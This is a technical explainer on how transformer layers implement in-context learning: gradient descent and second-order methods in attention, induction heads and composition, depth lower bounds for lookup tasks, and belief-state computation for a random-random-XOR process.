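$$A = \frac{1}{1.5 \times 2.5 + 0.5 \times 2.5} = 0.2,$$

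the step size in the example. A step of 0.4 would have solved that prompt at once, but on a prompt with larger inputs it would overshoot. The best fixed step is a cautious compromise, and it approaches 0.4 as the number of pairs grows.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) independently reached a similar result for a different data distribution. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the optimum. Ahn and colleagues credit Zhang, Frei and Bartlett with later proving that training does find it for a single layer.

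### What is proved for deeper stacks

The results for several layers are weaker. Ahn and colleagues found a global optimum for two layers, but only after fixing most of the weights at zero, so that each layer could change the labels but not the inputs, and requiring the remaining matrices to be symmetric. Under these restrictions, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, two steps of gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate are optimal.

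For any number of layers, they proved only that certain preconditioned methods correspond to critical points, where the slope of the training loss is zero or arbitrarily close to it. A critical point need not be a minimum, and they showed that the loss can have several. When they trained three-layer models, the weights approached the predicted form with an error close to zero. But those models had the same entries fixed at zero as in the theorems, so the experiments do not show what an unrestricted stack would learn.

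More is known about looped models, which apply one layer with the same weights repeatedly. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) showed that such a model can carry out several preconditioned steps. According to *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the 2024 paper's error bound was no better than the bound for a single step. The 2025 paper proves that the best looped model can make the error as small as desired if the number of loops grows at least logarithmically with the input's dimension.

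### Trained stacks improve on gradient descent

When von Oswald and colleagues trained stacks of linear attention layers, the stacks outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. The reason is that a layer can change the inputs as well as the labels. The researchers named the resulting method GD++. At each layer it also applies

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the example inputs and $\gamma$ is a constant.

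Suppose $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, meaning that the inputs vary a lot in one direction and little in another. If we absorb the factor $1/N$ into the step size, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in each direction by $1 - \eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 1$, the error in the first direction vanishes after one step, but the error in the second shrinks by only 10 per cent per step. A much larger step size would make the error in the first direction diverge. The extra update in GD++ changes each eigenvalue to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the eigenvalues become 0.25 and 0.09, so their ratio falls from 10 to about 2.8. The next layer can then safely use a step size of 4, which removes 36 per cent of the error in the second direction. The query's input goes through the same transformation, so the labels remain a linear function of the inputs.

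A trained looped model with two passes matched GD++ almost perfectly in both its weights and its predictions, with only two fitted constants. A model with five layers and separate weights for each needed ten. Its predictions also matched closely, but averaging its trained weights with the constructed ones raised the error, so the evidence for this deeper model comes mainly from its predictions.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method

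Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that trained transformers do something much faster than gradient descent. The exact solution of the example is $\sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 10/5$. The iterative form of Newton's method approximates the division by improving a guess $m$ for 1/5:

$$m \leftarrow 2m - 5m^2$$

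Starting from $m = 0.1$, the implied weight $10m$ compares with gradient descent as follows:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the relative error at each step, while Newton's method squares it. Four Newton steps therefore reduce the error as much as eight gradient steps, and five reduce it as much as sixteen. Methods like Newton's are called second-order because they also use the curvature of the error.

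Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-type model, with softmax attention, MLPs and a causal mask, on prompts of up to 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. They fitted a new readout at every layer and found how many steps of Newton's method, and how many of gradient descent, best matched its predictions. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match the same layers, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps.

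They then made the inputs vary 100 times as much in some directions as in others, and chose new directions for each prompt. The model did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as before, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This is also evidence against a preconditioner stored in the weights, like the one in Ahn and colleagues' theorems, because no fixed matrix suits directions that change with each prompt.

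The evidence shows much more about how fast the predictions improve than about how the layers improve them. BFGS, another second-order method, matched the layers similarly, so Fu and colleagues do not claim that the model runs Newton's method specifically. They proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations, but their construction uses one layer per iteration and has no softmax or causal mask. A trained model that gains about three iterations per layer must be doing something else. The new readouts are also probes, so they do not show that later layers build on these predictions.

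*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that GD++ is a second-order method if its constants are well chosen. To reach an error $\epsilon$ when the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is $\kappa$, gradient descent needs on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps. GD++ needs only about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$, as Newton's method does. Fu and colleagues accept this result and see it as support for their view. A layer of GD++ takes a gradient step on the labels and also makes the next step more effective, so for linear attention the gradient-descent and second-order descriptions are both partly right.

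Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, provide probably the best evidence that trained stacks work this way. They trained linear attention models to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression as a special case. One head per layer was enough, and its combined weight matrices were almost diagonal, so three numbers describe each layer. When a single entry is missing, the update they derived from these numbers is GD++. Running the update reproduced the model's activations after each of four layers, with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. They obtained the same rule when they restricted the heads' dimension or divided the data between heads. Here the weights explain each layer's step, which comparing predictions could not do for the GPT-2-type model.

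### Bringing back the softmax

An ordinary softmax head cannot reproduce the gradient step exactly, because it returns a weighted average of the labels. In the example, let the scores be 0.1 times the products $x\,x_i$, so 0.3 and 0.6 for $x = 3$. The weights are then 0.43 and 0.57, and the head returns 3.149. Most of this is simply the average label, 3. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a second head can remove the average if it uses the opposite scores and the model subtracts its output:

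| Query | Head with positive scores | Head with negative scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=3$ | 3.149 | 2.851 | 0.298 |
| $x=6$ | 3.291 | 2.709 | 0.583 |

The difference almost doubles when the query doubles, as a linear prediction should, and the output matrix can scale the difference up. In trained two-head layers, the unwanted entries of the two QK matrices had nearly opposite signs and cancelled. The predictions were much closer to those of gradient descent than with one head, but still not as good.

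The subtraction does not recover exactly the same step. For small scores, the difference is proportional to

$$x \cdot \frac1N\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)\, y_i,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input, so the softmax has in effect centred the inputs. This fits *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), which finds that one layer of multi-head softmax attention learns approximately a "debiased" gradient descent predictor. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, it learns a preconditioned version.

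Other parts of a normal transformer also change the solution. If inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens, a model must first copy each label to its input's position. In a two-layer model that von Oswald and colleagues trained on such prompts, the first layer seemed to do this, and the model matched one gradient step instead of two. The number of layers is therefore not a reliable count of the optimisation steps a model performs.

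Layer normalisation may let a model avoid the repeated steps of gradient descent. Gradient descent replaces a division such as 10/5 with repeated multiplication and addition, but layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses this division to build a small linear-attention model that approximates the exact solution directly. Trained models partly resembled the construction, but the match was generally incomplete, and at least one run may not have used the normalisation for the division. The paper calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". Its models had too few layers for a fair comparison with many gradient steps, so it mainly shows that an alternative to gradient descent is possible.

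A training signal doesn't determine which algorithm a layer learns either. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies prompts whose labels are classes instead of numbers. It proves that a single layer trained to imitate a gradient descent step learns a normalised step, which rescales the gradient.

### Pretrained language models

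All these networks were trained throughout on regression or a closely related task. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that results from such networks reveal little about language models, which learn from ordinary text. Some weights implement gradient descent, but pretraining does not necessarily find them.

The researchers tested the claim on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta, with four text classification datasets. They gave the model up to eight labelled examples in the prompt, then compared its output with that of a copy fine-tuned on the same examples. The most probable next tokens differed more between the two methods than between two prompts that listed the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate. It reached 42 per cent with eight news articles, and needed hundreds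 of examples to reach an accuracy comparable to prompting with a few.

The comparison is good evidence against the broad claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it, but weaker evidence about the narrower idea that some layers run gradient descent on a small internal model. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the value matrix of a single layer, but they acknowledge that they could not search all the places where such a model might be.

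Two of their other arguments also have limits. They note that more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. But the zeros depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the residual stream and the weights together would fill them in without changing the computation. They also point out that gradient descent on a batch ignores the order of the examples, whereas LLaMA's answers depend on it. This difference rules out exact batch gradient descent, but a causal mask would make any layer-by-layer version depend on order too. They also tested two common variants that process examples one at a time, and found them much less sensitive to order than prompting.

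*Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis for in-context learning, which it describes in terms of implicit changes to the weights. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. They proved that attention can combine these answers as a reinforcement learning method would, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. They also found that attention weights correlated strongly with the scores in several language models. Many mechanisms could produce that correlation. For example, a model that only picks out good examples to imitate would show it too. Nobody has yet identified weights in a pretrained language model that carry out successive optimisation steps, as Lutz and colleagues did for linear attention.

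## Two layers that continue repeated text

In the regression models, each layer applied much the same step to the previous layer's output. Two attention layers trained to predict text can instead do different parts of one task. A head in the first layer writes information at certain positions, and a head in the second layer uses it to choose where to attend. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in small attention-only models and named the second-layer head an induction head. Induction heads continue passages that appeared earlier in the text, even nonsensical ones.

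### Three ways for heads to combine

A second-layer head reads the residual stream after the first layer has added to it. Suppose the first layer has one head. The vector at position $i$ is then $e_i + u_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $u_i$ is what the first head moved there. If we multiply out the second head's score for destination $i$ and source $j$, leaving out the scaling factor, we get four parts:

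$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} e_j + u_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} e_j + e_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} u_j + u_i^\top W^{(2)}_{QK} u_j$$

The part with no $u$ compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. Where $u_i$ appears, the first head has changed the query, which is Q-composition. Where $u_j$ appears, it has changed the key, which is K-composition. The first head can also change the second head's values. This is V-composition, and it affects what the second head moves but not where it attends. Each kind has its own product of weights:

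| | What the first head changes | Weight product |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | Query at the destination | $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ |
| K-composition | Key at the source | $W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ |
| V-composition | Value at the source | $W^{(2)}_{OV} W^{(1)}_{OV}$ |

With V-composition, two heads act like a single one, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$, and its OV matrix is the product in the table. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. This may be why Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. Two layers of 12 heads each have 144 virtual heads. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a virtual head, because their effect passes through the softmax.

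### The composition score and its correction

Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream, so many pairs of heads hardly interact. To find the pairs that do, Elhage and colleagues calculated a score from the weights. For K-composition it is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{(2)}_{QK} \rVert_F \, \lVert W^{(1)}_{OV} \rVert_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the second head reads nothing that the first one writes, and it cannot exceed 1. Random matrices overlap by chance, so the researchers subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shape. Most pairs of heads scored well below that average.

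The score depends only on the weights and treats all directions alike. It can show that a route between two heads exists, but not how much the model uses it on real text. *formalizing composition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for a better definition and reports that its first attempt was too coarse for real systems.

In the original figure, the two-layer model had only one significant form of composition, which was K-composition between a single first-layer head and some of the second-layer heads. The figure was wrong. To save computing time, the researchers' software had reordered the matrices inside each product. Moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other leaves the trace unchanged, but it can change the Frobenius norm. Take

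$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $AB$ and $BA$ have trace 0, but $AB$ has norm 0 and $BA$ has norm 1.

Chris Olah, who had worked on the paper, later published a correction. The explanation of induction heads still holds, and K-composition with the original first-layer head is as important as before, but the model contains more composition than the first figure showed. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The faulty formula had accidentally measured how much a second-layer head's query uses the directions the first-layer head writes to. Induction heads need this overlap, so they stood out, and almost no other composition was visible.

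### From "A B … A" to "B"

Suppose a tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text so far is "Dursley was D". A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the residual stream:

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "D" | (start of text) |
| 2 | "urs" | "D" |
| 3 | "ley" | "urs" |
| 4 | "was" | "ley" |
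| 5 | "D" | "was" |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, "D". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head added, so the matching key is at position 2, one place after the earlier "D". The head attends to that position, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of "urs". If the next token is "urs", the same steps predict "ley".

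In terms of the four-part score, an induction head relies on the part with $u_j$ alone. If the previous-token head is perfectly sharp, this part is

$$e_i^\top \, W^{(2)}_{QK} W^{(1)}_{OV} \, e_{j-1},$$

and it must be large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. When nothing matches, the induction heads in this model attend to a special start token and add almost nothing.

As in a one-layer model, the match shares attention with every other position. If every other position scores 0, the match needs a score of about 5 to get 97 per cent of the attention among six positions, and a little over 10 among 1,000. The required score grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so a small head can handle quite long texts.

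Unlike the copying heads in a one-layer model, an induction head uses what followed the current token earlier in the same text, so its predictions can be more confident and depend less on what the training data looked like.

The induction head's attention pattern explains the prediction well, but the previous-token head's pattern does not show what that head is for. Elhage and colleagues add that gradient-based measures of importance could also fail here. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change to the key has almost no effect, so these measures would assign little importance to the token before that position, even though the match depends on it.

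Q-composition can also produce this behaviour. A first-layer head finds the earlier "D" and copies its position to the current token, and the second-layer head then attends to the position after it. The Alignment Forum post *induction heads illustrated* points out that this requires heads to move positional information. Some models add position vectors only to the inputs of queries and keys, so value vectors cannot pick them up, although transformers seem able to recover positions by other means.

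### Tests of the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. This is weak evidence because a model may have learned that text in training. They then generated a sequence of random tokens and repeated it three times, producing text that looks nothing like the training data and that general knowledge of language doesn't help predict. The heads attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token, as the explanation predicts.

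They also checked the weights. An induction head must match identical tokens in its QK circuit and copy tokens in its OV circuit, so both expanded tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head was at the positive extreme on both measures. The researchers had selected these heads for strong K-composition, so they considered whether the result was circular. But a large product of weights could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not involve the OV circuits. The eigenvalues are still no more conclusive than for one-layer models.

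To find out whether virtual heads mattered, the researchers had to remove terms that appear only when one multiplies out the equations. They did it by running the model several times:

1. In a normal run, they recorded all attention patterns.
2. With these patterns frozen, they saved each head's output but passed on zeros. The resulting loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. They repeated this but passed on the outputs saved in the previous run, which adds the effect of every head acting alone.
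4. Another repetition adds the pairs of heads chained through their values.

The chained pairs lowered the loss only slightly, and most of the single heads' contribution came from the second layer. The frozen patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test isn't evidence against either. It was also run on one small model, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

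*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a test on a small model that had reached 99.99 per cent accuracy. The researchers removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell only to 99.98 per cent, so by then the first layer was helping almost entirely through its effect on the second. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had also lowered the loss directly, perhaps as skip-trigrams.

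### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer would have to be very large to do the same job, even with a strong MLP. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, where the task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. If a one-layer model with $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision per number solves this task for all sequences of length $n$, then the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. This holds even for an alphabet of three symbols.

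The proof turns the model into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit at that place. Alice may send Bob one message, and he may not reply. Her message needs at least $k$ bits. With fewer, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would get the wrong bit for one of them at any place where they differ.

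Now suppose Alice's string is 1011 and Bob wants the third bit. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with Bob's symbols. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark:

$$0\;\mathbf{1}\;0\;\mathbf{0}\;?\;\mathbf{1}\;0\;\mathbf{1}\;?$$

A model that solves the task outputs the symbol after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants. But in a single layer, what a position contributes to the final position depends only on its own symbol, its place and the final symbol, which is always a question mark. Alice can therefore add up the contributions from her positions without knowing Bob's number. For each head, she sends the weighted average $r_A$ of her values and their total weight $Z_A$ before normalisation. Bob calculates the same for the rest of the sequence and combines the two:

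$$\text{output} = \frac{Z_A\, r_A + Z_B\, r_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

Alice's message is a constant times $hmp$ bits long. Bob can then finish running the model and read off his answer, so $hmp$ must grow with $k$. A more powerful MLP makes no difference, because Bob can already apply any function to the result.

The argument fails with two layers because the previous-token head in the first layer can copy Bob's symbol from the position before into the vector at each of Alice's positions. Alice can then no longer calculate her share alone. Two layers are enough with a constant number of heads and dimensions and precision that grows with $\log n$, so the gap between one layer and two is exponential. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head per layer is enough, with no MLP. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers can also match on any fixed number of preceding tokens,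 not just one. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a similar communication argument shows that a small single layer cannot check whether nested brackets are balanced.

The theorem describes how a one-layer model's size must grow with the length of the text, but it doesn't prove that any particular one-layer model will fail. A block with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 12{,}288$, and since the constant is unspecified, the bound may not rule out such a block handling texts of several thousand tokens. The theorem also applies only to models that give the right answer on every sequence, so a smaller model could still do well on most ordinary text. Sanford and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found it hard to train one-layer models on a version of the task, while two-layer models learned it.

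### Several lookups in a row

An induction head makes one lookup. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, defined a harder task, $k$-hop, in which each lookup starts from the result of the last. Take the sequence

$$d\; e\; c\; d\; b\; c\; a\; b\; a.$$

The previous $a$ before the final one is at position 7, and $b$ follows it at position 8. The previous $b$ is at position 5, and $c$ follows it. Two more hops give $d$ and then $e$, so the answer for four hops is $e$.

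With one hop per layer, the number of layers would grow with $k$. A transformer can do much better because every position performs lookups at the same time. After two layers, each position can hold a pointer to the place one hop away. In the third layer, each position goes to the place its pointer indicates and picks up the pointer stored there, which gives two hops. The fourth layer does the same with two-hop pointers:

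| Position | Token | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $a$ | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | $b$ | 6 | 4 | none |
| 6 | $c$ | 4 | 2 | none |
| 4 | $d$ | 2 | none | none |

Position 2 holds $e$. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one head each are enough for $k$ hops, so six layers are enough for 16 hops.

They also argue that one cannot do much better, but this result depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. Under this conjecture, if many machines each store a small part of a network of $N$ points, they need a number of message rounds that grows with $\log N$ to tell whether the points form one ring or two rings of half the size. Such machines can imitate each layer of a transformer in a fixed number of rounds, so a transformer that succeeded with too few layers would refute the conjecture. The bound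 covers models whose width times number of heads grows more slowly than $k$.

They proved, without assuming the conjecture, that a recurrent network needs either $k$ layers or, for a fixed number of hops, a state that grows in proportion to the text's length. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate tokens has to write at least $k$ of them unless it is very large.

Trained models followed the formula closely. GPT-2-type models with MLPs and two to six layers were trained on sequences of 100 tokens and up to 16 hops. Models with four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. Doubling the width also improved results about as much as adding a layer. The attention patterns in deep enough models often matched the pointers in the construction, with the number of hops roughly doubling from layer to layer. This is good evidence that the models double their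 lookups, although a matching pattern does not by itself prove that later layers use what a head retrieved.

### More heads than the task needs

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a similar task and traced complete circuits. In the retrieval problem, a text contains pairs such as "c d … b c … a b", and the query "a" should lead through "b" and "c" to "d", which takes three steps ($D = 3$).

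Muşat proved that the task needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers under two assumptions. The first is that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and the second is that it then copies everything they contain. Each position therefore holds a continuous stretch of the chain. The base is 3 because a stretch can merge with one on each side in every layer, which makes it about three times as long. For $D = 3$ the formula gives 1.6, so the task needs at least two layers, and for $D = 5$ it needs at least three. The first assumption is doubtful for real attention, because a head that spreads its attention evenly lets a position collect something from every position, including those with which it shares nothing. The result is better evidence about models that follow the chain link by link than about transformers in general.

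To see which circuits training produces, Muşat trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer on texts with four interleaved chains of three steps. In each model, only four of the 12 heads carried the information, and three would have been enough. In one model, a single head could have replaced the two in layers 7 and 11. The first useful head always linked the two tokens of a pair, like the previous-token head of an induction circuit, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly between models. One therefore could not have derived the circuits from the task, and one cannot tell how many steps the task needs from the number of layers or active heads.

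Muşat tested the circuits by replacing their attention patterns with artificial ones. Heads that seemed useless attended uniformly or only to their own position, and each useful head put all its weight on the expected source. The mean squared error rose from below 0.01 but stayed below 0.05. Removing one more connection raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89, except when the first useful head attended uniformly, which raised it to only 0.05 to 0.1. Muşat concludes that this head does not contribute directly but enables the later ones. The ablation supports the claim that it does not contribute directly, but it can't show that the head enables the later ones, because their attention patterns were already fixed. The first head plausibly helps them find their sources, but the evidence for this is the similarity to an induction circuit.

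Training succeeded only when the model also had to output the intermediate tokens of each chain. When models had to output only the last token, all 64 failed at three steps, regardless of how many layers they had. In a 24-layer model without MLPs, an induction circuit formed first, and heads for later steps then appeared one after another, building on it. The models of Sanford and colleagues may have had a similar advantage, because their training mixed easy cases with few hops and harder ones.

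### When two layers learn something other than induction

Two attention layers can form an induction head, but they won't necessarily do so. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a model with two attention blocks and two MLPs on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and a table giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. The researchers drew the tables once, before training. Given part of a sequence, the model must predict the next state.

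It can do this by counting within the sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen. Or it can recognise which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and use a memorised table, which needs fewer observations. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, so there are four strategies, and the model passes through distinct phases that correspond to them:

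| Phase | Basis of the prediction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | How often each state has occurred | Block 1 averages over the sequence and MLP 1 converts the average into a prediction |
| $G_2$ | What followed the current state earlier | Block 1 fetches the previous state and block 2 acts as an induction head |
| $M_1$ | The training chain that fits the state frequencies | Block 1 averages and the MLPs retrieve that chain's probabilities |
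| $M_2$ | The training chain that fits the pairs | Block 1 fetches the previous state, MLP 1 encodes the pair, block 2 averages the pairs and MLP 2 retrieves the probabilities |

In $G_2$, the induction head attends to every match instead of just the latest. If the current state has occurred three times before, followed twice by state 4 and once by state 7, the head averages the states that followed, giving 2/3 to state 4 and 1/3 to state 7. The task requires weights that sum to one, as attention weights do.

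In $M_2$, the MLP between the attention blocks (MLP 1) is essential because it gives each pair of neighbouring states a vector that is not just the sum of a vector for the first state and a vector for the second. With such sums, the averages over the sequences $aabb$ and $abab$ would be identical. Their neighbouring pairs differ, but in both sequences the first states of the pairs are $a, a, b$ and the second states are $a, b, b$, in some order.

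Block 1 attends to the previous state in both $G_2$ and $M_2$, so its attention pattern cannot show which circuit the model uses. Gibson and colleagues distinguished the circuits by ablating connections instead of whole components. For each connection, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over many sequences and measured how much the prediction changed. In $G_2$, the induction head's queries, keys and values came mainly through MLP 1, although an induction head does not need an MLP. Models restricted to slightly altered versions of the circuits kept much of their performance.

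The clearest result came from activation patching, in which the researchers took the output of block 2 from a sequence from chain B and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain A. In the $M_2$ phase, the model then predicted using chain B's table. The output of block 2 therefore carries the identity of the chain, while the current state reaches MLP 2 by another route. Patching had a similar effect in the $M_1$ phase.

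Which circuit forms depends on the number of chains. All models started in $G_1$, then went on to memorise if there were fewer than about 94 chains, or abruptly developed an induction head if there were more. Close to the threshold, some of the 64 models developed the head early and others never did, with hardly any cases in between. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race in which the circuit that becomes useful first leaves the other with little error to learn from. To test this, they slowed the learning of previous-state attention without otherwise changing the model, which roughly doubled the threshold. In a second test, they gave MLP 2 the identity of the chain, which makes memorising easier, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

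The change is abrupt because fetching the previous state does not help an induction head until block 2 matches on it, and block 2 has nothing to match until block 1 fetches it. In a simplified model with eight parameters besides the positional ones, the researchers found that weak regularities in the data start the process. For example, these chains are slightly more likely than chance to return to the state of two steps ago, so guessing that the next state will be the same as the previous one works slightly better than chance. As the researchers had predicted, when they removed this regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

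Above the first threshold, models formed an induction head, but with enough training they switched to memorising unless there were more than roughly 7,000 chains. This second threshold is extrapolated, and another estimate from the same study puts it at about 5,000. Experiments with a reduced model suggest that the limit comes mainly from MLP 2, which has to turn the averaged vector into the right probabilities. Removing one of MLP 2's hidden layers lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

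The averaging circuit can also generalise to unseen chains. If the averaged vector has about 100 dimensions or more, one for each pair of states, and the training data contain enough chains, the vector can hold the frequency of each pair, and MLP 2 can compute the prediction from these frequencies. The reduced model, which could not match states, used this method to predict unseen chains almost as well as possible.

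## Belief states spread across several layers

In the models trained on Markov chains, a memorising circuit had to combine neighbouring states in an MLP before the next attention block could average them, because individual states did not carry enough information. Belief updating can have the same problem, though not in Mess3, the three-state process from the one-layer experiments, because each Mess3 token is evidence about the hidden state on its own. One attention block can therefore approximate the right belief by adding a separate correction for each token. For other processes such a sum is almost useless, and for one of them researchers could recover the beliefs only from several layers taken together.

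### Two random bits and their XOR

The random-random-XOR process emits two random bits, then their XOR, and repeats. The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so 0, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 are possible groups. The predictor sees one long string of bits and does not know where the groups begin. There are five hidden states:

| State | Situation | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| S | A new group is about to start | Random |
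| F0 | The group's first bit was 0 | Random |
| F1 | The group's first bit was 1 | Random |
| X0 | The XOR is due and equals 0 | 0 |
| X1 | The XOR is due and equals 1 | 1 |

Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs for the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 0:

| Tokens so far | S | F0 | F1 | X0 | X1 | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
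| 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the last row, the three latest bits are 1, 0, 0. They cannot be a group, because the XOR of 1 and 0 is 1, not 0, so the process cannot be in S. Only 36 different beliefs can occur, whereas the beliefs in Mess3 form a fractal. Because the five probabilities sum to one, the beliefs lie in a four-dimensional space.

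### Why single tokens contribute nothing

The constrained update starts from the belief in the top row and adds, for each past token, the change that this token alone would justify. The second row shows what a single 0 justifies. It moves 1/6 from F1 to F0 and leaves everything else as it was, so in the order of the table the correction is

$$c(0) = (0,\ \tfrac16,\ -\tfrac16,\ 0,\ 0).$$

One step later, F0 has led to X0 or X1 with equal probability, and so has F1. The two parts of the correction cancel:

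$$c(0)\,T = \tfrac16\left(0, 0, 0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) - \tfrac16\left(0, 0, 0, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) = 0$$

The same holds for a 1. Earlier tokens therefore contribute exactly nothing to the constrained belief, which depends only on the latest token. The latest token doesn't help predict the next bit, which is random after both F0 and F1, so a network that implemented the formula perfectly would do no better than chance.

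The spectral form of the update gives the same result. The corrections, which shrink by the factor $1-3x$ per step in Mess3, belong here to the eigenvalue 0 and so vanish at once. The matrix $T$ of this process also has two complex eigenvalues of size 1, which reflect the cycle of three steps. Once a predictor has worked out where the groups begin, that information remains valid for the rest of the sequence. A single bit contains no information about where the groups begin, because 0 and 1 are equally likely at every point of the cycle.

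The information lies in combinations of bits. Shai and colleagues note that the process has zero correlation between pairs of tokens but has higher-order structure. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the XOR of two bits becomes their product. The product of the two latest bits separates X0 from X1. We need products of three bits to find where the groups begin, because the three bits in every complete group multiply to +1.

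The exact belief can then be computed by weighting three hypotheses about where the groups end. Each hypothesis starts with weight 1, which doubles for every complete group whose product is +1 and drops to 0 if any complete group's product is −1. After 0, 1, 1, 0, the first hypothesis has the complete group 0, 1, 1 and the start of a new one, the second has the complete group 1, 1, 0, and the third has no complete group. Their weights are 2, 2 and 1, and dividing by the sum gives the probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 in the table.

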